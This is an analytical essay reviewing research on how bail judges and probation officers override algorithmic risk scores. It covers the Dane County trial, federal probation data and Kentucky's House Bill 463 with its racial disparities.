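The most quoted result, that nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had released people at random, is much less certain. The estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, and it ranges from 14% to 92% across the paper's alternative calculations. The lowest figure is for defendants with felony charges, and the estimate is 20% when only missed court dates count as misconduct.

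The 14.7% estimate also implies, oddly, that the defendants judges jailed were safer than the ones they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and about 16% of those misbehaved. If 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released, then only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have. Yet about two in five of the jailed defendants had a score that called for detention, and 29% of the released defendants with such scores misbehaved. The judges may have chosen that badly, but a small error in the estimate could also explain the result. If 14.7% is one point too low, the figure for jailed defendants rises by about six points.

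The researchers also note that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate per released defendant. On the same figures, though, the number of people who misbehave would rise from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants.

The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable because, at the lower scores, at least one judge usually released every defendant, so the researchers hardly needed to extrapolate. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

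### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to pick out the best 10%, so the researchers used a looser definition of high-skill: having more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm. Nineteen of the 62 judges qualified. Their misconduct rates averaged 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other 43 averaged 3.5 points above it. Because the researchers sorted the judges by their results, luck probably exaggerates this gap.

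The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. They also had similar experience and politics. Police work was the only personal background that clearly mattered. Former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference to private information. For each group of judges, they trained a model to imitate the group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The two models performed almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.7 points lower than their model's, while the other judges' rate was 2.8 points higher than their model's. Something outside the algorithm's inputs seems to have helped the high-skill judges and misled the others.

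It is unclear what gave the high-skill judges their advantage. The researchers added the other facts in the pretrial reports, such as homelessness and the officer's warnings, to the model, but these explained less than a tenth of a point of the advantage. Judges usually decided before the hearing, so they had few other sources of information. The high-skill judges may have noticed details in the reports that the researchers' coding missed, or part of their advantage may not come from information.

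The evidence about what misled the low-skill judges is better. They were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address than a similar defendant without one, while the high-skill judges were 3 points less likely. Such an address does little to predict misconduct. The low-skill judges also gave less weight than the high-skill judges to a charge of violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct.

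The judges also seem to have overreacted to alarming cases. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or other serious violent felony while on pretrial release, that judge's release rate fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gave the judge almost no information about the next defendant. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. The algorithm had recommended releasing most of the additional people detained, and the misconduct rate among those still released hardly changed.

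A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that the low-skill judges' release rate fell about 12 percentage points by the second shift, while the high-skill judges' rate did not fall. The difference between the groups is suggestive, since a gap that large would have about a 6% chance of appearing if both groups reacted alike.

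Angelova and colleagues also asked judges how much various facts mattered when they decided whether to set money bail, and 28 answered. Low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic facts, mainly race. High-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. With so few respondents, a few more replies could easily change these results. Court records show a difference in the same direction on race, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

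The claim that the best judges are also fairer than the algorithm calls for similar caution. The researchers measured the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who would behave equally well if released. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and judges with smaller gaps were more likely to be in the high-skill group. But when they used each judge's exact performance instead of sorting judges into two skill groups, the link between accuracy and fairness disappeared.

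### Were these mistakes of prediction?

Most judges did worse than the algorithm on each kind of misconduct. The share was 76% for missed court dates alone, 89% for new arrests and 94% for new violent arrests. The law in this city allows bail judges no aim except preventing misconduct, though they may still care more about some kinds than others. But the data don't support the explanation that judges look unskilled because they worry only about violence and ignore the risk of a missed hearing.

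Some judges may also have been lenient toward certain people regardless of risk. The researchers repeated the analysis separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. But a judge who is lenient toward defendants with jobs or young children could still look like a bad forecaster, because the analysis didn't group defendants by those traits.

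Money bail is a bigger problem for the measure. The study counts defendants who pay bail as released and those who can't pay as detained, so it treats the outcome as the judge's choice even though it may have depended on the defendant's money. Of the defendants released despite a recommendation to detain, 82% had paid money bail. Many of these "lenient overrides" were therefore bail orders that would have counted as following the algorithm if the defendant had been unable to pay.

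Angelova and colleagues reply that a judge who sets bail should be able to predict whether the defendant can pay, and that low-skill judges were bad at this. Low-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than high-skill judges with similar defendants. But bail can't fully explain their poor results, because the defendants they released without requiring payment had a misconduct rate about 3 points higher than those high-skill judges released the same way at the same scores.

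The measure also assumes that a defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him. High-skill judges ordered drug or alcohol treatment 9 percentage points more often than other judges, and supervision 13 percentage points more often. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, these judges may have been better at managing the people they released, which is still to their credit, but no better at choosing whom to release. That would also help explain why the researchers found so little evidence of the information these judges were thought to be using.

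### Prediction mistakes in New York

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when we can show that a judge predicts badly. An outsider usually doesn't know how much risk a judge will tolerate or what she saw in court, but some patterns are hard to justify at any tolerance for risk. Suppose a judge releases most defendants in their twenties, and 30% of those she releases commit misconduct. She jails half of the defendants over 50, though we know from more lenient judges that at most 20% of those she jails would have committed misconduct if released. She could reduce misconduct without jailing more people by jailing some of the young defendants and releasing the same number of older ones. Unless she cares about age for its own sake, she has misjudged the risks.

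Rambachan derived a statistical test for systematic mistakes and applied it to New York City's bail judges. This produced the 20% estimate quoted in Courthouse News. The estimate is a minimum because a judge can predict badly and still make decisions that could have another explanation. It is compatible with the 90% from the mid-Atlantic city, which counts judges who did worse than a particular algorithm, whether or not anyone could prove they made systematic mistakes.

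Even 20% is a lot for professionals. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, argue that the task is hard even for experienced judges because people generally reason poorly about probabilities. Neither study measures how judges respond to a recommendation they can reject, so both support the finding about overrides only indirectly.

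### The Dane County trial

The randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tests recommendations directly. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers withheld the Public Safety Assessment from the judge and the lawyers in a random half of defendants' first hearings.

In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that the recommendations modestly changed judges' decisions but did not clearly change anything else they measured. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, judges released 45% on a signature when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. Across all defendants, 28% committed a new offense when the judge saw the score and 27% when the judge did not. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not clearly change either.

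This may be partly because cash bail deterred few people. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if released on cash bail. If that is right, even perfect decisions about who should pay bail would have had little effect on crime or court attendance.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use the 1,891 first-arrest cases in the trial's interim data to test whether judges' decisions were correct. They count cash bail as correct if the defendant would have misbehaved if released on a signature bond, and as needless otherwise.

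| Who decides | Share given cash bail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 25% | |
| Judge who sees the score | 26% | no clear difference from the judge alone |
| Score alone | 36% | more needless bail than the judge; clearly more errors for violent crime |

Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Nor did he become clearly better at picking out the recommendations that were wrong.

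No court in the trial let the score decide alone, so comparing it with the judge depends on the cases where he rejected its recommendation. In the 948 cases where he saw the recommendation, he released 162 people for whom the score recommended bail. We know how those people behaved. If 5% of them were arrested for a violent crime, the rate in the whole sample, then the judge was right about 154 of them and the score about eight, so the score made 146 more errors. He also required bail from 70 people for whom the score recommended release on a signature, and we don't know how they would have behaved if released. Even if the score was right about all 70, it would still have made 76 more errors than the judge, or 8% of the 948 cases.

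The gap is smaller for new crimes of any kind, which about 25% of the defendants committed. In the score's best case, the same calculation shows it making only 11 more errors than the judges, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers' actual method uses more information about each defendant, but it also shows the score's disadvantage most clearly for violent crime.

This comparison treats needless bail and a violent crime as equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the weights and found that, for violent crime, the judge alone is preferable if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. Many people would think a violent crime is more than three times as bad as needless bail, and at those weights the data don't show which is better. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better only if needless bail counts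 at least 1.63 times as much as releasing someone who misses court. The score alone was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

They also looked for cases in which the judge should follow the score. The best rule they found was to follow it only for defendants with fairly high scores on missed court dates and new crime, as well as a warning flag for violence. In the worst case, that rule would have reduced errors by less than half a percentage point.

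### Why the two studies differ

The biggest difference is that the Dane County comparison does not hold the release rate fixed. A policy of following the score alone would require cash bail from 36% of defendants, while the judge would require it from about 25%. Most defendants behave, so a policy that requires bail from another 11 people in every 100 will usually be wrong about most of those 11, even if it ranks defendants as well as the judge does. This is almost certain for violent crime. If five people in 100 would commit a violent crime, a policy that requires bail from 36 must be wrong about at least 31, while a judge who requires it from 25 could be wrong about as few as 20.

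If needless bail is a serious harm, the trial therefore gives good evidence that this county's recommendations were too harsh. It gives much weaker evidence that the judge predicted defendants' risk better than the score did. Angelova and colleagues test this directly by having the algorithm release the same number of defendants as the judge it is compared with.

Dane County's score was also less informative. Griffin and colleagues found that people with high scores for missed court dates missed only slightly more of them than people with low scores. An official who overrides a score like that gives up little predictive information. In the mid-Atlantic city, the agency built the tool on local data. Released defendants whom the tool recommended detaining were about twice as likely to misbehave as those it recommended releasing. A modern machine-learning model trained on the same facts improved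 on the tool by only 0.4 percentage points.

The judges may also have differed in what they knew and how good they were. In Dane County, prosecution and defense lawyers took part and received the score when the judge did, so the judge may have learned things at the hearing that a mid-Atlantic judge with a written report and a silent video link would not. The Dane County results also don't separate good judges from bad ones. If the court happened to have a judge like the better ones in the mid-Atlantic city, we could learn little from its results about judges elsewhere.

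Researchers could remove the largest of these differences without another trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method works for any rule that uses recorded facts, so researchers could use it to test a version of the score that requires bail only from the riskiest quarter of defendants, which is about the share the judge required it from.

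## Overrides by probation and parole officers

Probation and parole officers mostly score people who already live in the community, so researchers can check whether each person was arrested again, whatever risk level the officer chose. Researchers can't observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Officers also record both the original risk level and the one they replaced it with, so researchers can compare how well each predicts reoffending. In most studies that made this comparison, officers used overrides mainly to raise risk levels, and the changed levels predicted reoffending worse than the originals.

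### How an officer changes a risk level

Federal probation officers in the United States supervise people who have left federal prison or received probation instead of a prison term. They score each person on 15 items about criminal history, education and work, drugs and alcohol, social ties and attitude to supervision. Totals run from 0 to 18, with 0 to 5 rated low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. The risk level guides how often the officer sees the person or checks with family, employers and treatment providers.

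*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) explains that an officer who thinks the score misstates someone's risk can choose another level. Court policy allows this, as a "policy override", for four groups: people convicted of sex offenses, people with a pattern of violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. An override for any other reason is called discretionary, and the officer must justify it in writing. A supervisor must approve both kinds, and under the policy overrides should be rare.

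Suppose a probationer named Teresa scores 5, which is low risk. Her drug problem accounts for some of those points. Her officer reads that she has relapsed twice, writes that the score understates her risk, and moves her to low/moderate with a supervisor's approval. Two years later, a researcher checks whether her arrest record looks more like those of people who scored low or people who scored low/moderate.

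### The area under the curve

Most of these studies measure accuracy with a statistic called the area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that everyone who reoffended had a higher risk level than everyone who did not, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

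| Person | Original level | Level after override | New arrest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | high | high | yes |
| Ben | moderate | moderate | yes |
| Carl | moderate | moderate | no |
| Dee | low | high | no |
| Ed | low | low | no |

Two people here reoffended and three did not, which makes six pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The original levels order five pairs correctly, and Ben and Carl tie, so the area under the curve is 5.5/6, or 0.92. After the officer moves Dee to high, Dee ties with Ana and ranks above Ben, and the area drops to 4/6, or 0.67. If Dee had reoffended, the same override would have raised the area from 0.67 to 0.92.

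### The federal results

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people whom federal officers first scored between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them, nearly always raising it. Among the people with overrides, the original levels predicted new arrests over the next two years better than the changed levels did, with an area under the curve of 0.67 compared with 0.56.

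| Type of override | People | Original levels | Changed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offense (policy) | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

These figures are a weaker test of officers' judgment than they look. Officers moved 93% of the sex-offense group to the high level. When nearly everyone in a group has the same level, the area under the curve for that group has to be close to 0.5, even if the officers were right that all of them were dangerous. Discretionary overrides, by contrast, usually raise a person by one level. If officers raised everyone in a group by one level, the order within the group and the area under the curve would stay the same, even if nobody deserved the change.

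The researchers also matched people who had overrides with similar people who did not. Among those at the same final risk level, people with overrides had about 60% lower odds of a new arrest. But this compares people whom officers moved to high risk with people who scored high. It shows that the new label overstated the risk, not that the people moved were safer than others with the same score.

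To judge these overrides, we need to know whether people whom officers moved to a higher risk level reoffended more than people with the same original level whom officers left alone. Cohen and colleagues made this comparison in a 2016 study of 58,524 people. Those people were scored in the first 16 months of the period that the larger study covers, so the two samples almost certainly overlap.

| Original level | New arrest within a year, no override | New arrest within a year, moved to high | Monthly contacts, no override | Monthly contacts, moved to high |
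|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| High | 32.0% | | 3.3 | |

At every risk level, the people whom officers moved to high had almost exactly the same arrest rate as those left in place. The pattern was much the same for violent arrests, with a rate of 0.6% for low-risk people whether or not officers moved them to high, compared with 8.7% for people who scored high. This is much stronger evidence than the drop in the area under the curve, because if officers had noticed real danger that the score missed, the people they moved should have been arrested more often than those they left in place.

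Overrides made predictions only modestly less accurate overall, since officers left more than 90% of people where the score put them. The study's counts imply that the area under the curve for all 58,524 people fell from about 0.70 to about 0.67. The effect on the high-risk group was larger. Overrides doubled its size from 3,356 people to 6,686, and the share of the group with a new arrest within a year fell from 32% to about 22%. This would have made it harder for officers to concentrate on the people most likely to reoffend.

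Officers rarely lowered a person's risk level. Only 2% of overrides did so, and only six of the 3,356 people who scored high were moved to a lower level. The few downward overrides look reasonable, since 6.5% of the 62 people moved from low/moderate to low had a new arrest, compared with 10.9% of those left at low/moderate. But 6.5% of 62 is only four people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

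### Studies in Canada and Ohio

Most of the other research comes from Canada and uses versions of the Level of Service Inventory, a widely used scoring tool that also has an edition for young people. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) compared people convicted of sex crimes with others under supervision. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used a large set of Ontario records. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) studied people on probation or released from custody. Cohen and colleagues (2020) also review two studies of young people, one by Schmidt and colleagues in Canada and one by McCafferty in Ohio.

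| Study | People scored | Share overridden | Direction | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 adults | 35% for sex crimes, 15% for others | about 90% upward | worse on every measure of reoffending |
| Orton and colleagues | 40,539 people | 15.4% | 94% upward | generally worse |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 people | 6.5% | 61% downward | worse among those overridden |
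| Schmidt and colleagues | 388 youths | 74% for sex offenses, 42% for others | all upward | worse |
| McCafferty | 11,008 youths | 7% | | slightly worse, possibly by chance |

In Guay and Parent's study, officers lowered 144 people's risk levels and raised 93, and the changed levels predicted worse. Because most of the overrides were lenient, this is evidence against the idea that officers predict badly only because they are too cautious. The study had only 237 overrides, which is too few to conclude much about any particular kind of override.

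The Ontario data contain a possible exception for sexual reoffending. Orton's master's thesis on the same records, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), found that for people convicted of violent or sexual offenses, the original levels were clearly better at predicting new offenses in general. The changed levels were slightly better at predicting new sexual offenses, but the difference could be due to chance. Among people convicted of non-violent offenses, overrides made no clear difference. In a much smaller sample of young people, Schmidt and colleagues found that overrides made predictions of sexual reoffending worse too.

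Evidence from several places consistently indicates that overrides fail to improve prediction, but it is less consistent on whether they do much damage. Where officers override 7% of risk levels, even poor choices have little effect on overall accuracy.

### Sex offenses, race and gender

Federal officers overrode the level of 77% of people convicted of sex offenses, compared with 12% for firearms offenses, 11% for violent offenses and 5% for drug offenses. Policy encouraged this by recommending that officers start people convicted of sex offenses at the highest level while they investigated, then lower the level for those who turned out not to be a serious danger. Some of these overrides were therefore precautions, so judging them as predictions is a little unfair.

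The general-purpose score worked for people with sex-offense overrides, although officers had also doubted that it would. Within two years, 6.5% of those who scored low had a new arrest, compared with 25% of those who scored moderate. The courts have since changed the policy to require officers to finish a thorough background investigation before they assign a level. The published figures predate that change.

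Sex offenses also explain most of the gaps between groups. In the 2016 study, officers overrode 11.1% of white people's levels and 6.4% of Black people's, so white people more often got a harsher level than their score called for. For discretionary overrides alone, the rates were 3.1% and 2.8%. Officers overrode 10.1% of men's levels and 5.6% of women's, but women had a slightly higher rate of discretionary overrides. In the larger study, 68% of the people with sex-offense overrides were white and only 2% were women.

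That larger study still found a racial gap in discretionary overrides, with rates of roughly 6% for white people, 5% for Black people and 4% for Hispanic people. Some of the gap may come from record-keeping, because officers often entered a sex offense as a discretionary reason. The 2016 study reclassified those cases as policy overrides, but the 2020 study did not. Neither study tests whether officers' overrides were more accurate for one race than for another. In Canada, a 2015 study by Wormith and colleagues found that overrides made predictions worse for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people.

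### The reasons officers gave

In the 2020 study, the most common reason officers wrote down for a discretionary override was drug and alcohol problems (25%), followed by mental health (14%), failure to comply with rules (12%) and a violent history (12%). More than half of the reasons concerned things the score already measured, such as drug use, criminal history and employment.

Teresa's officer made this kind of override by counting her drug problem again after it had already raised her score. The override could still be right if drug problems have too little weight in the score, but then the agency could correct the weight for everyone. Very few of these reasons describe a broken-leg case.

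Other reasons had little to do with risk. Officers cited location monitoring in about 9% of discretionary overrides, and unpaid fines or restitution in some. Both add to an officer's workload, and officers may have raised the risk level to reflect that. An agency could record the extra work separately without changing the risk level.

### Could closer supervision hide officers' successes?

An officer who raises someone's risk level also supervises that person more closely. If supervision prevents crime, some people moved up may have been as dangerous as the officer thought but stayed out of trouble because of the override. Closer supervision could also bias the results in the other direction, because an officer who visits more often is more likely to discover a new crime. The federal studies limit this second problem by excluding arrests for technical violations (breaches of supervision rules).

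Cohen and colleagues (2020) respond that the arrest rate for everyone with an override was 15.0% under both the original and the changed levels, so supervision can't explain the lower rates at the higher levels. This reply fails because both totals count the same people and the same arrests, so they would match however much crime supervision had prevented.

The contact figures from 2016 are better evidence on whether supervision explains the low arrest rates of people whom officers moved up. Low-risk people moved to low/moderate had 1.6 contacts a month, and 3.6% of them had a new arrest within a year. People who scored low/moderate and stayed there had 1.7 contacts a month, and 10.9% had a new arrest. If the two groups were equally risky, nearly the same amount of contact must have worked far better on one than on the other. The gap is even wider among people supervised as high risk. Those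 moved up from low had 3.1 contacts a month and an arrest rate of 4.2%, while those who scored high had 3.3 contacts and a rate of 32%. Supervision would also have had to bring each group that was moved up down to the arrest rate of people with the same original level, which would be a strange coincidence.

A smaller effect of supervision is harder to rule out. For example, 6% of the low-risk people moved to high might have had a new arrest under ordinary supervision, and the extra contacts might have reduced this to 4.2%. The officers would then have been right to see some added risk, but wrong to treat these people like those who scored high. Supervision might also have prevented some crimes and exposed others, leaving the arrest rate roughly unchanged.

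The objection is more serious for sex offenses because of differences in treatment. Among low-risk people, the probation office paid for treatment for 81% of those with a sex-offense override and 10% of those without an override. Similar numbers of contacts can't account for that difference. If the treatment worked, the arrest figures understate how risky the group with sex-offense overrides was at the start.

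Some evidence suggests that closer supervision does little for people who score low. *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders* (Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp, 2016) concludes that the federal policy on supervising low-risk people changed officers' practices without compromising community safety. To test overrides directly, researchers could take people whose overrides a supervisor had approved and randomly choose half to be supervised at their original level. If officers were spotting real danger, that half should have more new arrests than other people with the same scores.

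## Kentucky judges and the racial gap in bail decisions

Federal probation officers raised white people's risk levels more often than Black people's, mainly because of a policy on sex offenses. In Kentucky, white defendants instead received more lenient bail decisions. Before a 2011 law recommended release without money bail for most defendants, Black and white defendants received it at similar rates. Afterward, white defendants received it much more often. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendation more often. But a gap also appeared between Black and white defendants who had the same risk level and the same judge, which is better evidence that overrides can add bias.

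### House Bill 463

Kentucky has scored arrested people for risk since 1976, but judges were long free to ignore the scores, and many did, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* (Molyneaux, 2024). In June 2011, House Bill 463 made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk and required judges to consider the score when setting bail. The Intercept (2020) counts Kentucky among the first states to require judges to consider risk scores.

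Under the early wording of *Pretrial release and bail options*, in the Kentucky Revised Statutes, the court "shall order" low-risk defendants released on their own recognizance (a promise to return) or on an unsecured bond, which costs nothing unless the defendant breaks the promise. Moderate-risk defendants were to get the same release, but the court also had to consider conditions such as electronic monitoring or drug testing. But judges had the final say on how much risk each defendant posed, so they could still set money bail.

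Besides changing bail, the law dealt with sentencing policy, the Department of Corrections and drug offenses, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 463* record. This complicates any comparison of bail decisions before and after June 2011. If the other provisions changed whom police arrested or prosecutors charged, judges would have faced a different mix of defendants, and their bail decisions could have changed even if their habits had not.

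### A small rise in releases that did not last

Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, published the first large study of the results, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, in 2018. It covers 1,030,732 Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016. Release without money bail rose sharply when the law took effect, then declined as judges gradually returned to their old habits.

The effect on who left jail was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. They estimate that it would have risen by 37 points, to 100%, if judges had always followed the recommendation. This estimate assumes that everyone offered release without money bail would have gone home. Some might have stayed in jail for other reasons, such as a warrant from another county, but the law clearly achieved only a small part of what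 it recommended. Within a couple of years, the release rate had fallen below its level before the reform.

The median judge granted release without money bail to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so overrode the recommendation nearly two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others almost never did. Defendants could still leave jail after an override by paying bail. If 67 of every 100 defendants left jail and 37 of them owed nothing, about 30 must have paid. This also helps explain why a large change in bail decisions had such a small effect on the number of people in jail, because many of the people now released without money bail would previously have paid to get out.

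Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial increased after the reform. Some increase is likely whenever a court releases more people, even if it chooses them well. A legislature has to weigh this harm from leniency, but the increase doesn't show that the judges who kept setting bail had correctly identified the dangerous defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac think that politics explains some of the resistance. Kentucky elects its trial judges, who may fear losing votes if someone they release commits a crime. A recommendation for leniency could shield a judge from some of the blame, but in Kentucky this protection seems to have been too weak to change most decisions for long.

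*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) estimates that Kentucky's later automatic release program cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with no clear effect on new arrests. The program covered people arrested for minor offenses, so its results don't show what full compliance with House Bill 463 would have done. But they suggest that judges' discretion was a large part of why the 2011 law changed so little.

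### The gap between Black and white defendants

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants got release without money bail at about the same rate. According to a *Wired* report by Tom Simonite, reprinted in Low (2019), *The Reason Algorithms Have Made Courts Less*, the rate for Black defendants then rose only slightly, to a little over 25%, while the rate for white defendants jumped to more than 35%. The gap stayed at roughly 10 points through early 2016, even though Kentucky replaced its checklist with a more complex tool in 2013.

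The law therefore helped white defendants more, but this doesn't show that any judge treated a Black defendant worse than a similar white one. Stevenson attributed the difference to geography. Judges in rural counties, where most defendants were white, granted many more releases without money bail than before, while judges in urban counties, where more defendants were Black, changed their habits less. After accounting for regional differences in trends, she found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention.

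To see how this can happen, suppose a state has two counties with one judge each, and every defendant is at moderate risk.

| | Pine County | Mill County | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Released without money bail before the law | 20% of each group | 20% of each group | 20% of each group |
| Released without money bail after the law | 50% of each group | 25% of each group | 45% of white defendants, 30% of Black defendants |

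Before the law, the state has no racial gap. Afterward, the Pine judge follows the recommendation for half of all defendants and the Mill judge for a quarter, regardless of race. The Pine judge releases 400 white defendants and the Mill judge 50, which is 45% of the state's 1,000 white defendants. They release 50 and 100 Black defendants, respectively, which is 30% of the state's 500. The state now has a 15-point gap, even though each judge releases Black and white defendants at the same rate.

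The gap still matters because a Black defendant in this state is less likely to benefit from the reform than a white defendant with the same risk level, and the legislature might reasonably want to fix that. Both judges already treat the races alike, so training them to do so wouldn't narrow it. The state would have to get the Mill judge to follow the recommendation as often as the Pine judge does.

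A difference between counties also doesn't prove that race played no part. The Mill judge might have resisted the new default because so many defendants in Mill County are Black, even if the judge treated every defendant there the same way. The resistance could also have come from a fuller docket, local politics or more worry about violent crime, and the release rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

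Whiter counties in Kentucky were more responsive to the law on average, but a white defendant in Boyd County, where more than 90% of residents are white, still had a poor chance of benefiting from it. *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, reports that only 17% of defendants there were released without money bail in 2018.

### Differences within one judge's decisions

Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) looked for differences that geography could not explain. The data cover 383,080 bail decisions that 563 Kentucky judges made about male defendants. Albright used regressions to estimate how often Black and white defendants were released without money bail, holding other recorded facts constant.

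The analysis can be understood as three comparisons, each addressing a different explanation for the gap:

1. Across the state, did the difference between Black and white defendants at the same risk level grow after June 2011? If it did, the change can't be due simply to one group having more high-risk defendants.
2. Did judges in whiter counties respond more to the new default than judges in counties with more Black residents? This measures the kind of difference that separates Pine from Mill.
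3. When the same judge handled Black and white defendants at the same risk level in the same period, did the judge override the recommendation equally often? Differences between counties can't affect this comparison, because both defendants faced the same judge.

Like Stevenson, Albright found that the statewide gap grew and that judges in whiter counties followed the new default more. But geography explained only part of the gap, because the same judges were also more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. According to Molyneaux's account of the paper, this disparity was not visible before the law.

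Suppose that in the invented state, after the law, the Pine judge releases 50% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants, while the Mill judge releases 25% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants. White defendants still get 450 releases out of 1,000, or 45%. Black defendants now get 40 in Pine and 80 in Mill, which is 120 out of 500, or 24%. The statewide gap is 21 points. If each judge had released Black defendants at the same rate as white defendants, the gap would have been 15 points, so the judges' unequal treatment accounts for the other 6.

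The same split works for any number of judges. Let $w_j$ be the share of the state's white defendants who come before judge $j$, and $b_j$ the share of its Black defendants. Let $r^W_j$ and $r^B_j$ be the rates at which that judge releases each group without money bail. The statewide gap is

$$\sum_j (w_j - b_j)\, r^W_j \;+\; \sum_j b_j\,(r^W_j - r^B_j)$$

The first sum is the part of the gap that arises because Black and white defendants are spread differently across judges, and the second is the part that arises because individual judges release the two groups at different rates. Here the first sum is 15 points and the second is 6. These figures are not estimates for Kentucky, and Albright's regressions also account for other facts about each case.

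Albright suggests that the difference appears among moderate-risk defendants because judges may draw different conclusions from the same score depending on the defendant's race. "Moderate" was vague enough that a judge could take it to mean "almost low" for one defendant and "almost high" for another. In Simonite's report, Albright argues that courts should put as much effort into training people to use predictions as into the predictions themselves. Kentucky's pretrial agency said in 2019 that it talked with judges about implicit bias in how they interpreted scores, but that doesn't show that the talks changed any decisions.

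### Two findings that people often merge

Later accounts sometimes combine Stevenson's results with Albright's. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, for example, states that the Kentucky tool widened racial disparities and failed to increase releases because judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Albright found the difference in treatment, while Stevenson found that the increase in releases didn't last. The difference in treatment can't explain much of Stevenson's result, because most white defendants didn't get release without money bail either. The reform would have fallen far short of its goal even if judges had treated Black defendants like white ones.

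Stevenson's and Albright's findings on race don't necessarily conflict, because they measured different outcomes. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. Albright found a racial difference in bail decisions, even among those made by the same judge. If a judge sets bail of $500 for a Black defendant and releases a similar white defendant without bail, the unequal decision costs the Black defendant money, but both men go home if he can find the $500.

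Albright's result also concerns moderate-risk men, whereas Stevenson's covers defendants generally. A difference in one group can be hard to see in an average that includes everyone else. The law may have made judges' bail decisions less equal without making detention measurably less equal. That would be less dramatic than the merged version, but still a harm.

### Does the difference show bias?

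Defendants with the same risk level can have different risk totals. If the Black defendants in the moderate group had higher totals on average, a judge who noticed the facts behind those totals might have set bail for them more often without considering race. In later work on Kentucky, Albright compared people with the same algorithmic risk and also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. Differences within the moderate range are therefore less likely to explain the result.

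Judges may also have had private information, such as a pretrial officer's report that a defendant had threatened a witness. If such facts were more common in Black defendants' cases, they could produce a racial gap even if judges were unbiased.

This explanation can hold even if judges did not treat Black defendants more harshly before the law took effect. Their cases may always have contained more worrying facts, and a gap can still appear later without any change in the cases or in the judge's view of them. Suppose a judge hears 100 white and 100 Black defendants, all at moderate risk, and sorts their cases by what the officer says.

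| Type of case | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 20 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 40 | 20 |
| Worrying | 40 | 60 |

Before the law, the judge releases people without money bail only if their cases are trivial, so the release rate is 20% for both white and Black defendants. After the law, the judge also releases people with ordinary cases, and the rate rises to 60% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants. The judge applies the same standard to everyone, and the 20-point gap appears only because the more lenient standard includes ordinary cases, which are more common among white defendants.

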